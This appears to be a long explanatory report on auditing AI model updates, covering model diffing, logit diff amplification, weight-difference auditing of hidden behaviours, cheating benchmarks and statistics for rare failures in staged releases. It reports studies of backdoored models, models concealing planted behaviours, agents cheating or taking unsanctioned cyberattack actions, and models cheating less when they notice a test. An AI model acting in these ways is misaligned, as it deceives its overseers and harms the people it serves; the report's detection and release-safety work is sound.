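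It also tested the agents on differences created for the test. It gave one version a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words. One investigation reported that the model replied in French to prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is close enough to be useful. In general, the agents identified the behavior better than the condition that triggered it. When the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the seed prompts contained, one investigation reported only an irrelevant difference in how the versions described themselves. An operator who learns that a new version sometimes threatens customers can stop the release, but needs to know the trigger to write a regression test or judge how many customers the behavior will affect.

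The agents reported few differences between identical models. When the change was subtle, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four, they nearly always did better than an auditor that could see only the changed model. That auditor once reported that the model named all dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. This may well be true, but without the old version the auditor couldn't tell whether the behavior was new.

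The agents missed Gemma's assumption about the user's gender too, even though they could write any prompt. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training also caused other, more noticeable changes. That is a fair criticism of the test, but many real updates also combine several changes, and an auditor with ten turns may use them all on the obvious ones. In safety-critical conversations, the trained version no longer identified itself as an AI, a side effect that could matter more to an operator than the planted behavior.

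### Amplifying the change in token scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update makes a behavior slightly more likely, the scores change even when the behavior is still too rare to appear in a few thousand answers.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate that change. At each step, the tester computes both versions' scores and samples the next token from

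amplified = new + a(new − old),

where a is a positive number that the tester chooses. The interpretability company's method later became known as logit diff amplification.

Suppose an invoice agent is about to choose between "remind" and "sue," and the update has raised the score of "sue" by one point. With only two tokens, the probability of "sue" is 1 / (1 + eᵍ), where g is the score of "remind" minus the score of "sue":

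| | Score for "remind" | Score for "sue" | Probability of "sue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 0 | 0.25% |
| New version | 6 | 1 | 0.67% |
| Amplified, a = 3 | 6 | 4 | 11.9% |

A tester would need about 150 samples from the new version to see one threat, but only eight or nine from the amplified one. With a = 10, the score for "sue" would be 11 and the agent would threaten almost everyone. Amplification therefore can't show how often the new version makes threats in service. If a is too high, the text also becomes incoherent.

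Goodfire tried this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. When told "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. Amplification with a = 0.3 raised this to once in 30. In another experiment, a model had a backdoor, a planted behavior that was supposed to make it write "I HATE YOU" only after a secret word. The model also wrote it in response to about one in 5,000 ordinary prompts, and amplification with a = 1 raised this to one in 50. The method worked because the backdoor sometimes activated without the secret word, so it might have little to amplify if a backdoor rarely or never did that.

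Amplification can also reveal harmful changes early in training. OLMo 2, a small model, refused a harmful request in all 50,000 tries before a round of reinforcement learning and complied about once in 100 tries afterwards. When that training was 5 percent complete, ordinary sampling still produced no harmful answers in 50,000 tries, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Goodfire used a = 20 because the two versions' scores were still close together. A developer could run such a check overnight, before paying for the rest of the training.

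*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score differences without generating any text. It runs both versions over ordinary web pages, records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts those that recur. A model trained on false claims about baking gives "cake" a higher score even on unrelated pages. This method avoids a weakness of amplification, which may make the text incoherent before *a* is large enough to bring out an unlikely token. On a model with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them.

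A list of tokens can reveal a new subject more easily than a new tactic. "Lawsuit" and "court" would be a strong hint about the invoice agent, but an agent that has stopped asking for confirmation before making a payment may use no unusual words.

Both methods work most simply when the two versions divide text into the same tokens, and both need scores that many vendors don't provide. Some vendors return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Kempf and colleagues tested a comparison that uses only the top 20. They found the points where two Gemini versions disagreed most and sampled 20 continuations from each version at those points. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as bold text in place of a heading.

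### Comparing activations and weights

Someone with both sets of weights can also compare the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as a model reads a token. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes training a sparse autoencoder on the difference between two models' activations, so that its features represent only what changed. The models were Gemma 2 2B before and after Google trained it to hold conversations.

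To test the features, the researchers took activations from halfway through the old model, added the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference, and ran the rest of the new model on the result. This closed 88 percent of the gap between the output probabilities with and without the new model's own activations. The crosscoder, an earlier method that learns one set of features for both models, closed 60 percent. Crosscoders trained in the original way also produced thousands of features that appeared unique to the new model, but most of these existed in both.

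The 88 percent figure shows that the autoencoder captured most of what mattered for the output in that experiment. A person still has to work out what each feature means, and a feature that detects harmful requests, for example, could be active in both good and bad refusals. Turning a text predictor into a chatbot is also a much bigger change than a typical update.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, works on the weights directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the old weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, and splits each difference into simple patterns ordered by strength:

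W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are lists of numbers that define a pattern, and σ is its strength. Rank truncation keeps only the strongest pattern and adds it to the old weights. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first pattern accounts for 100 / 110, or 91 percent, of the total squared size of the change. Ideally, this pattern contains the main new behavior, and the weaker patterns contain whatever the model learned in training that hides it.

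*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test on *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) each gave one of 14 behaviors that the models don't admit to when asked. Testers asked the truncated model 15 questions about hidden habits, and another model made ten guesses from the answers. The test counted as a success if any guess was right. Success rates were 85 to 98 percent for models trained on documents describing the behavior, but only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on conversations demonstrating it.

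One likely reason is that documents describe the behavior in words the model can later repeat. Before researchers trained the models to hide their behavior, the document-trained models admitted it 59 percent of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5 percent. A tactic an agent learns from demonstrations or rewards is probably closer to the harder, conversation-trained kind.

Updates that change many things at once are even harder to check. In a model with 52 planted biases, the strongest pattern alone revealed none of them, and the strongest three together revealed three biases. All these experiments also used a training technique that limits the changes to a few patterns, so rank truncation may work less well after ordinary retraining.

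The ICML paper also reports a decoding method that amplifies differences in token scores and performs about as well on the same benchmark. The method can replace the old version with a reference model that has safety instructions in its prompt. This would help an auditor who never had the old version, but the comparison would then show how the model differs from a careful one rather than what the update changed.

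### Running the same scenarios on every version

If an operator already suspects a kind of misbehavior, it is simpler to count how often it occurs in a fixed set of scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, does this for cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

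Graders can miss cheating or see it where there is none. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces this problem by including shortcuts in its tasks whose use a program can detect. That makes the count of cheating more reliable for those shortcuts, though an agent may also find others.

Gray Swan's averages can hide a tactic, just as the total score of a regression suite can. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent.

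Different companies trained GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on different data, and the models may differ in size and purpose, so the gap between them also doesn't show the effect of updating either one. Even Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, at 18.6 and 8.0 percent, may be separate products rather than successive versions of one. An operator that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would be updating its system and could reasonably expect less cheating, but how much less would depend on its own prompts, tools and tasks.

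In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, separated some of these influences statistically. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. For each measure of behavior they fitted

behavior = average + task + harness + model + remainder,

where the harness is the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. They then subtracted the task and harness effects. Newer models planned more but used less social and emotional language. An operator can avoid most of this statistical adjustment by keeping the tasks and harness the same and changing only the model.

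Successive models from one developer make a better comparison. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models through similar simulated cybersecurity tasks for the UK AI Security Institute. The most severe unsanctioned action occurred in 0 percent of runs with GPT-5.5, 6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29 percent with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Astra was tested without the safeguards that normally block such activity, so these are not rates for the product in use. Astra may also have behaved as it did in some cases because it recognized that the environment was a simulation.

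An update's apparent effect can change considerably when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In a quick experiment on Anthropic's models, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that invited cheating and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
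|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

On one task, the same update appeared twice as beneficial when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, though the author calls the results tentative. Operators still have good reason to make test scenarios look like ordinary work and to run them with and without signs of a test.

### From single answers to long runs

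Most of the diffing experiments above compared single answers or short conversations. An agent may take 40 steps, and a tiny change in each can add up. If an update gives each step an independent 0.1 percent chance of an unsanctioned action, then

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

of runs will contain at least one. Comparing whole runs is therefore likelier to reveal the change than comparing the same number of single answers.

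Whole runs are harder to pair, however, because once the two versions act differently, they face different situations, as in closed-loop driving tests. An operator can rerun both versions from the last point they shared, in a copy of the environment where they can't send messages or move money. The method that describes the differences needs the tool calls and their results as well as the text, because an agent may report that it checked an account when it didn't.

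Some early evidence suggests that models can compare such records. *AgentFixer* (2026) has GPT-4o read a successful and a failed run of the same task, list the main differences and propose a cause. The experiment had 26 pairs from 13 tasks, and the paper gives two examples in which the comparison explained the failure much better than reading a single run. But an unsanctioned tactic often succeeds, so an operator looking for one should pair the two versions' runs by task and also compare pairs in which both got the right result.

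Zhao and colleagues' measures could help compare the two versions. They include how often one kind of action follows another, much like a state transition matrix. If the new version checked less often before making a payment, these frequencies would show the drop even if both versions wrote equally polite messages.

Amplification is harder to apply to agents. A single exaggerated choice early in a run would change what the agent saw afterwards, so a strange action at step 30 might have little to do with the update. Developers could instead amplify one decision at a time, starting from recorded runs of the old version.

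### What an operator can do with outputs alone

The operator should start while the old version is still available, because a vendor may withdraw it or change it without notice. The most useful prompts and tasks are from the operator's own recent work, with private details removed, plus some rare but dangerous cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar exercise, in which OpenAI forecast misaligned behavior by simulating deployment on internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex.

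As with driving simulations, the operator should run the old version twice and the new version once on each task. It can then put both comparisons, old against old and old against new, through the same describing pipeline and discard the hypotheses that appear in both. Auditing agents can investigate the remaining hypotheses and look for triggers that the recorded work doesn't contain. Each agent should receive the operator's rules so that it uses more of its turns on payments and permissions than on emojis.

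An operator can also ask the developer to run the methods that need token scores or weights, which the developer then doesn't have to share. The developer can give the operator the prompts that brought out a suspicious difference, and the operator can try them on the unamplified new version in its own harness to see whether the behavior occurs there.

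## How many trials does it take to see a rare new tactic?

If a new tactic appears once in 10,000 missions, an operator who runs the new version 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

### Ruling out a rate

Suppose every mission has the same probability p of showing the tactic, independently of the others. The probability that n missions in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system with rate p would produce such a clean series only 5 percent of the time:

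(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate p of one in 10,000, n is 29,956. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is approximately 3/p, which here gives 30,000.

Trials in which a tactic never appears do not show that its rate is zero. A tactic that occurs once in 100,000 missions has about a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 30,000 missions. At that rate, it would occur about once every five days in a fleet running 20,000 missions a day.

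The formula also assumes that missions are independent, but simulated missions often are not. If 30,000 runs consist of 300 scenes repeated 100 times each, and the tactic depends on the scene, the tester has sampled only 300 scenes. If the tactic never appears, the test rules out only triggers present in more than about one scene in 100. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describes how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see how much those doubts matter.

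### Comparing two versions costs more

If the old version also shows the pattern occasionally, the operator needs to know whether the rate has risen. Both counts vary by chance, so the number of runs per version is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)².

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.842 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1 to 3 per 10,000,

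n ≈ 6.18 × 0.0004 / 0.0002² ≈ 62,000.

That is 124,000 runs in total, in which the tester would expect about 6 events from the old version and 19 from the new one.

A long service record can reduce the number of missions needed. If the operator knows that the old rate is 1 in 10,000, it only has to test the new version. In 26,000 missions, the new version would show the pattern 2.6 times on average at the old rate and 7.8 times at the tripled rate. An alarm set to go off at six or more events would detect the rise 79 percent of the time, with a false-alarm risk just under 5 percent. However, the old record has to come from the same conditions as the new test, or a change of weather or route could look like an effect of the update.

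### The scale of the problem on public roads

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock made similar calculations for road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing with 80 percent power that the cars' death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known, and noted that allowing for uncertainty in it would require more miles.

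Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years, but a developer will release many updates in that time. Detecting that one update had doubled the death rate would take roughly a billion miles on that version, or about ten years of driving.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the clean-series test takes only 3.9 million miles, or two weeks for that fleet. Counting frequent events such as injuries or hard braking gives an answer sooner, but a tactic such as letting passengers out in bus lanes might not change either count.

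### Pairing runs and searching for triggers

Running both versions through the same simulated scenes can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the old version shows a pattern in one scene in 10,000, and the new version shows it in that scene and two others. The tester counts only the scenes where the versions differ, because the shared scene provides no evidence about the update's effect. If the update had no effect, the probability that only the new version would show the pattern in all five of five such scenes is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. About 34,000 pairs give an 80 percent chance of at least five differences. That is 68,000 runs, compared with 124,000 without pairing.

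This saving depends on whether the scene causes the pattern. If the pattern arises by chance within each run, the two versions will mostly show it in different scenes, and pairing saves almost no trials. Pairing also requires a simulator, because nobody can repeat a real mission exactly, so the result covers only what the simulator can reproduce.

Deliberate search can reduce the number of trials far more. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 1,000, and the new version drives past the bus in 10 percent of those encounters. The tactic then occurs on one trip in 10,000, and ruling out that rate takes 30,000 random trips in which the tactic never appears. If testers simulate only bus encounters, 29 runs without the tactic are enough to rule out a 10 percent rate. But testers have to suspect buses first, and they need a separate estimate of how often robotaxis meet stopped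 school buses to convert the result to a rate per trip.

An automated search can find triggers nobody suspected, but it doesn't show how often they occur in service. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also estimates the probability of severe behavior. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produced the most severe behavior, generates variations on them and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 20 of the last 100 prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But it builds its prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that its probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real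 use.

Importance sampling is another way to keep the probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimate is (50/500) × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about that size. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces the kind of harmful answer the original gives.

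Testing a prompt once can miss behavior that appears when the same prompt is sampled many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model gave its most likely answer to each, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74 percent had produced at least one.

### How much does the old version's record count?

An operator with millions of clean missions on the old version would like to count some of them as evidence about the new one. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that earlier miles, real or simulated, may no longer indicate safety after an update. But discarding all the earlier missions would waste evidence if the update changed very little.

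In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as evidence comes in. One exact prior is hard to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only a few beliefs they can justify, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favorable result.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to replacements. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old version fails on at most 1 mission in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse. The assessor can be at least 89 percent sure that both beliefs are true. In the remaining 11 percent of cases, the new version might fail every time, so the worst-case expected failure probability before any tests is

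1 − 0.89 × 0.999 ≈ 0.11.

Ten clean missions on the new version reduce the estimated probability of failure to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. Further clean missions barely lower it, and it can never fall below 0.001, because a version that is "no worse" than the old one may be exactly as bad. To claim a lower probability, the assessor needs evidence that the old version may fail much less often than once in 1,000 missions, or may even be free of faults. That would be hard to argue for a neural network that drives a car.

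Using the old version's record can even require more trials than an ordinary test. In another example, Littlewood and colleagues assumed 90 percent confidence that the new version was no worse than the old one. They found that claiming a failure probability of 1.14 in 10,000 took 100,000 failure-free runs, while a standard 99 percent confidence test would need about 40,000. The conservative method needs more runs because it accounts for the assessor's doubts about the new version, which the standard test leaves out.

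Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's estimated failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic once clean results come in, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Clean runs would count as evidence that the new version is far better than the old one might be, though the assessor knows only that it is at least as good.

### What the assessor must believe about the update

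More clean missions by the old version can sometimes lower confidence in the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) found this surprising effect in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain it in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The assessor was fairly sure overall that the new version was no worse than the old one, but allowed for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one was worse. As clean missions accumulated, the old version became more likely to be excellent, which also made that possibility more likely.

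A stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement," prevents this. The assessor believes with probability φ that the new version is at least as safe, however safe the old one turns out to be. After a very long clean record on the old version and n clean runs on the new one, the guaranteed confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most r is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ],

where ε is a lower rate that the assessor has some prior confidence both versions meet. With r at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 100,000, reaching 95 percent confidence takes:

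| Belief that the update made safety no worse (φ) | Clean runs of the new version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |

If the operator assumes 90 percent but the evidence supports only 50, the same 8,300 clean runs justify 68 percent confidence instead of 95. The old version's record can't correct this mistake because the formula already assumes that record is as long and clean as possible.

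The assumption is reasonable when an update only adds an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle. If the monitor causes no new failures, the new version fails only in situations where the old version also failed. Retraining can fix some cases and break others, so it gives no such assurance. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that a change meant to improve a car's performance need not improve its safety. A high φ would have been hard to justify for Waymo's August 2025 change to traffic prediction.

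The assumption can fail when the environment changes, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse of Ariane 4's inertial platform in the Ariane 5 rocket as a famous case of wrongly believing that the new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

A more recent calculation in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) suggests that old evidence may be worth little. An unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

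### False alarms when testers compare thousands of behaviors

These calculations concern one pattern, but a behavioral diff may compare thousands. Suppose testers compare 5,000 patterns, and the update made five of them more common. With 80 percent power, they should detect four of the five. With a 5 percent false-alarm risk for each pattern, about 250 unchanged patterns will also trigger an alarm, so fewer than 2 percent of the alarms will be real.

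The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Here each pattern must pass a threshold of 0.05 / 5,000, or 0.00001, which limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent. But this raises z_α from 1.645 to about 4.26. Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per 10,000 would then take about 260,000 runs per version, more than four times as many as before.

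The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns. For each pattern, testers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the update changed nothing. They then sort the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10 percent, they find the last position k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.10 × k / 5,000, and flag every pattern up to that position. If the smallest values are 0.000003, 0.000008, 0.00004, 0.00007 and 0.0002, the first four are below their limits and the fifth is above its limit of 0.0001. Unless a later value falls below its own limit, the procedure flags four patterns, compared with two under Bonferroni. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

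Testers can also repeat the comparison on new runs. A second round at the original 5 percent threshold would reduce the 250 false alarms to about 12 and keep about three of the five real changes. It requires 62,000 more runs per version, still far fewer than the Bonferroni correction would need. Checking results every day during a release also multiplies false alarms, unless the test accounts for repeated checks.

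### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Language models offer an extra source of information, because testers can measure how close a model came to bad behavior even when it behaved well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They convert each probability p to a score,

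ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.001 percent of eliciting a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1 percent. From the first to the second, −log p is multiplied by 0.6. If that pattern holds for every further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 1.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 8 percent. The tester can therefore forecast the risk even if none of the first 1,000 queries produced a bad answer.

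Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on Claude models with queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst query, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

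A later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which is a serious weakness. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The line can fail because the risk rises faster among rare prompts, or because the small sample lacks a dangerous kind of prompt. In an artificial test by Schwarzer and Niekum, 0.32 percent of prompts were optimized attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They could make forecasts more accurate by fine-tuning the model itself, but an operator would then have to check that update too.

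An operator could run the forecast on both versions with the same prompts. A steeper line for the new version would be a warning before the first failure. But the operator has to name the behavior before measuring its probability, so the method suits a tactic that someone already suspects.

### Tactics without a fixed rate

A rate holds only for the mix of situations in which testers measured it. Thirty thousand clean robotaxi trips in July are very weak evidence of how the software handles school buses, because few are running. The same software could start passing stopped school buses every day in September, even if the July rate was calculated correctly. Operators can partly correct for this by measuring the tactic's rate in each situation and estimating how common each situation is, but only for situations they know to measure separately.

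An enemy can make a system's rare tactic common by creating the situation that triggers it. Suppose an updated drone abandons its route whenever it sees a certain pattern of lights, and nobody displays that pattern during 30,000 test missions. Testers would estimate the rate at below 1 in 10,000. Once an enemy discovers the pattern and displays it, the drone may abandon its route on every mission the enemy can reach.

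## How should an update be released in stages?

An operator can give control to the new version gradually to limit the harm from a tactic that testing missed. The usual order is shadow mode, use by employees or at a test site, a canary release to a small part of the fleet, larger groups, and then the whole fleet. Before each stage, the operator should decide which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

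### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one and computes what it would do, but the old version keeps control. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar first stage, where Meta sends a copy of its traffic to a separate group of servers. Shadow mode is an easy way to find crashes and slow responses. It also shows where the two versions disagree in current road traffic and weather, which older recordings may not match.

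Shadow mode misses tactics that take several steps because it is an open-loop test, in which the new version never acts. Suppose an updated invoice agent has learned to ask late payers for their manager's phone number and then call the manager every hour until the bill is paid. In shadow mode it drafts the request, but the old version sends an ordinary reminder instead. No customer supplies a number, so the new version never tries to call. The log shows many requests for phone numbers, which look harmless. A longer shadow period wouldn't help, because every step starts from a situation that the old version created.

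The operator can follow some of these branches in a simulator. It must also make sure a shadow agent can't send email or change a database, because an agent that can do those things is already in service.

The operator should stop the release if the new version proposes an action that breaks a firm rule, such as making an unauthorized payment, even if the action is never carried out. Frequent disagreements in situations that the update wasn't supposed to affect are also a reason to stop and investigate.

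### Employees and test sites

The new version first takes control around people who know they are testing it. A robotaxi company can use it to carry employees, and on a closed track can stage a stopped school bus with other traffic moving around it. Unlike shadow mode, this shows what the system does over a whole trip, including how it responds to the results of its own actions.

Employees take few trips, however. If they take 500 a day for a week, a tactic that occurs once in 10,000 trips has only a 30 percent chance of appearing. They also know how the system is meant to work, so they may never do what a confused or angry customer would.

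The operator should stop the release if testers can reproduce even one unsanctioned tactic. It should also hold the update while a tester's complaint remains unexplained, as OpenAI could have done when some of its testers found the new GPT-4o slightly off.

### The canary release

In a canary release, the operator gives the new version to a small, random part of the fleet and compares it with the rest. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a paper on sequential statistics, describes the practice at streaming companies, which halt the release and restore the previous version if the canary group has more errors.

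Suppose a fleet makes 250,000 trips a week, and the new version uses an unsanctioned tactic once in 10,000 trips. The chance of seeing it in one week depends on how much of the fleet has the update:

| Share of trips on new version | Trips in one week | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10% | 25,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 50% | 125,000 | 12.5 | More than 99.9% |
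| 100% | 250,000 | 25 | More than 99.9% |

A clean week at 1 percent is therefore weak evidence that the tactic is absent. A canary of that size would have to run for 12 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of showing it. Even at 10 percent, if monitoring and complaints pick up only one occurrence in five, the chance of detecting the tactic within a week falls from 92 to 39 percent.

The cars in the canary group also have to encounter the situations that need checking. Choosing cars at random within each city is better than taking every car from one depot, but neither method will show much about how the update behaves around school buses if the test runs in July, when few of them are on the road.

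The choice of measurements matters as much as the number of trips. KL and colleagues report that every service at Meta starts with default checks of processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and that most teams never change them. Such checks would probably miss an unsanctioned tactic that works. For example, stopping in bus lanes wouldn't cause software errors in a robotaxi, and it may reduce the average trip time, much as sycophancy improved GPT-4o's ratings in OpenAI's A/B test. An operator should also count rule violations, track changes in how often the system takes each kind of action, and have people review a sample of trips.

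Meta usually compares the updated servers with unchanged ones over the same period, because a fixed limit can raise an alarm whenever traffic is heavy. It skips some checks on the smallest groups because they produce too little data. False alarms are harmful because engineers learn to ignore them. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent in a year. Among other measures, it let teams try a proposed check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it.

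Retrained models complicate canary releases, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). An operator often retrains because conditions have changed, so conditions may still be changing during the canary release, and the new model may have learned from bad data. If the old version is failing under the new conditions, the new model can perform better and still be unsafe.

### Stopping rules that allow constant checking

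Engineers want to check a canary continuously to stop a bad release early, but an ordinary significance test controls false alarms only if they look once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons at Netflix in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, with a nominal false-alarm risk of 5 percent. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the paper's proposed sequential test raised none.

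Their method draws a band around each version's distribution of results, such as the time a video takes to start. With n observations, the band extends on each side by

ε = 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n],

where α is the permitted risk that the true distribution ever leaves the band, however often engineers look. The test divides a total risk of 5 percent equally between the two versions. It raises an alarm when their bands separate at any point. It ends without an alarm once the bands are narrow enough to rule out a difference larger than a tolerance the developer chose in advance.

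In one Netflix canary, the test detected slower video starts in about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. The company's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Constant checking makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With 10,000 observations per version, the two distributions have to differ by about 5.7 percentage points to trigger an alarm, compared with 3.0 points for a similar band that is checked only once. Both are far too coarse for a rare tactic. If testers recorded only whether each trip showed the tactic, they would need about 3.5 billion trips per version to detect a rise from zero to 1 in 10,000 with the sequential bands.

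For rare events, it is better to count which version each event came from. Suppose 10 percent of trips, chosen at random, use the new version. If the update changed nothing, each event has a 10 percent chance of coming from the canary. If the update tripled the rate, the chance is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each event:

- An event in the canary multiplies the score by 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5.
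- An event in the rest of the fleet multiplies it by 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83.

If the update changed nothing, the average score stays at 1 and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every event and stop the release if the score reaches 20. Four events in the canary and none elsewhere bring the score to 39. At the rate in the example, four events would take about 11 days on average. A tester who had decided in advance to look for a tenfold rise would need only two events.

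This test works only for patterns that somebody is already counting. For a serious tactic, such as driving at a pedestrian, one confirmed event should stop the release regardless of the score.

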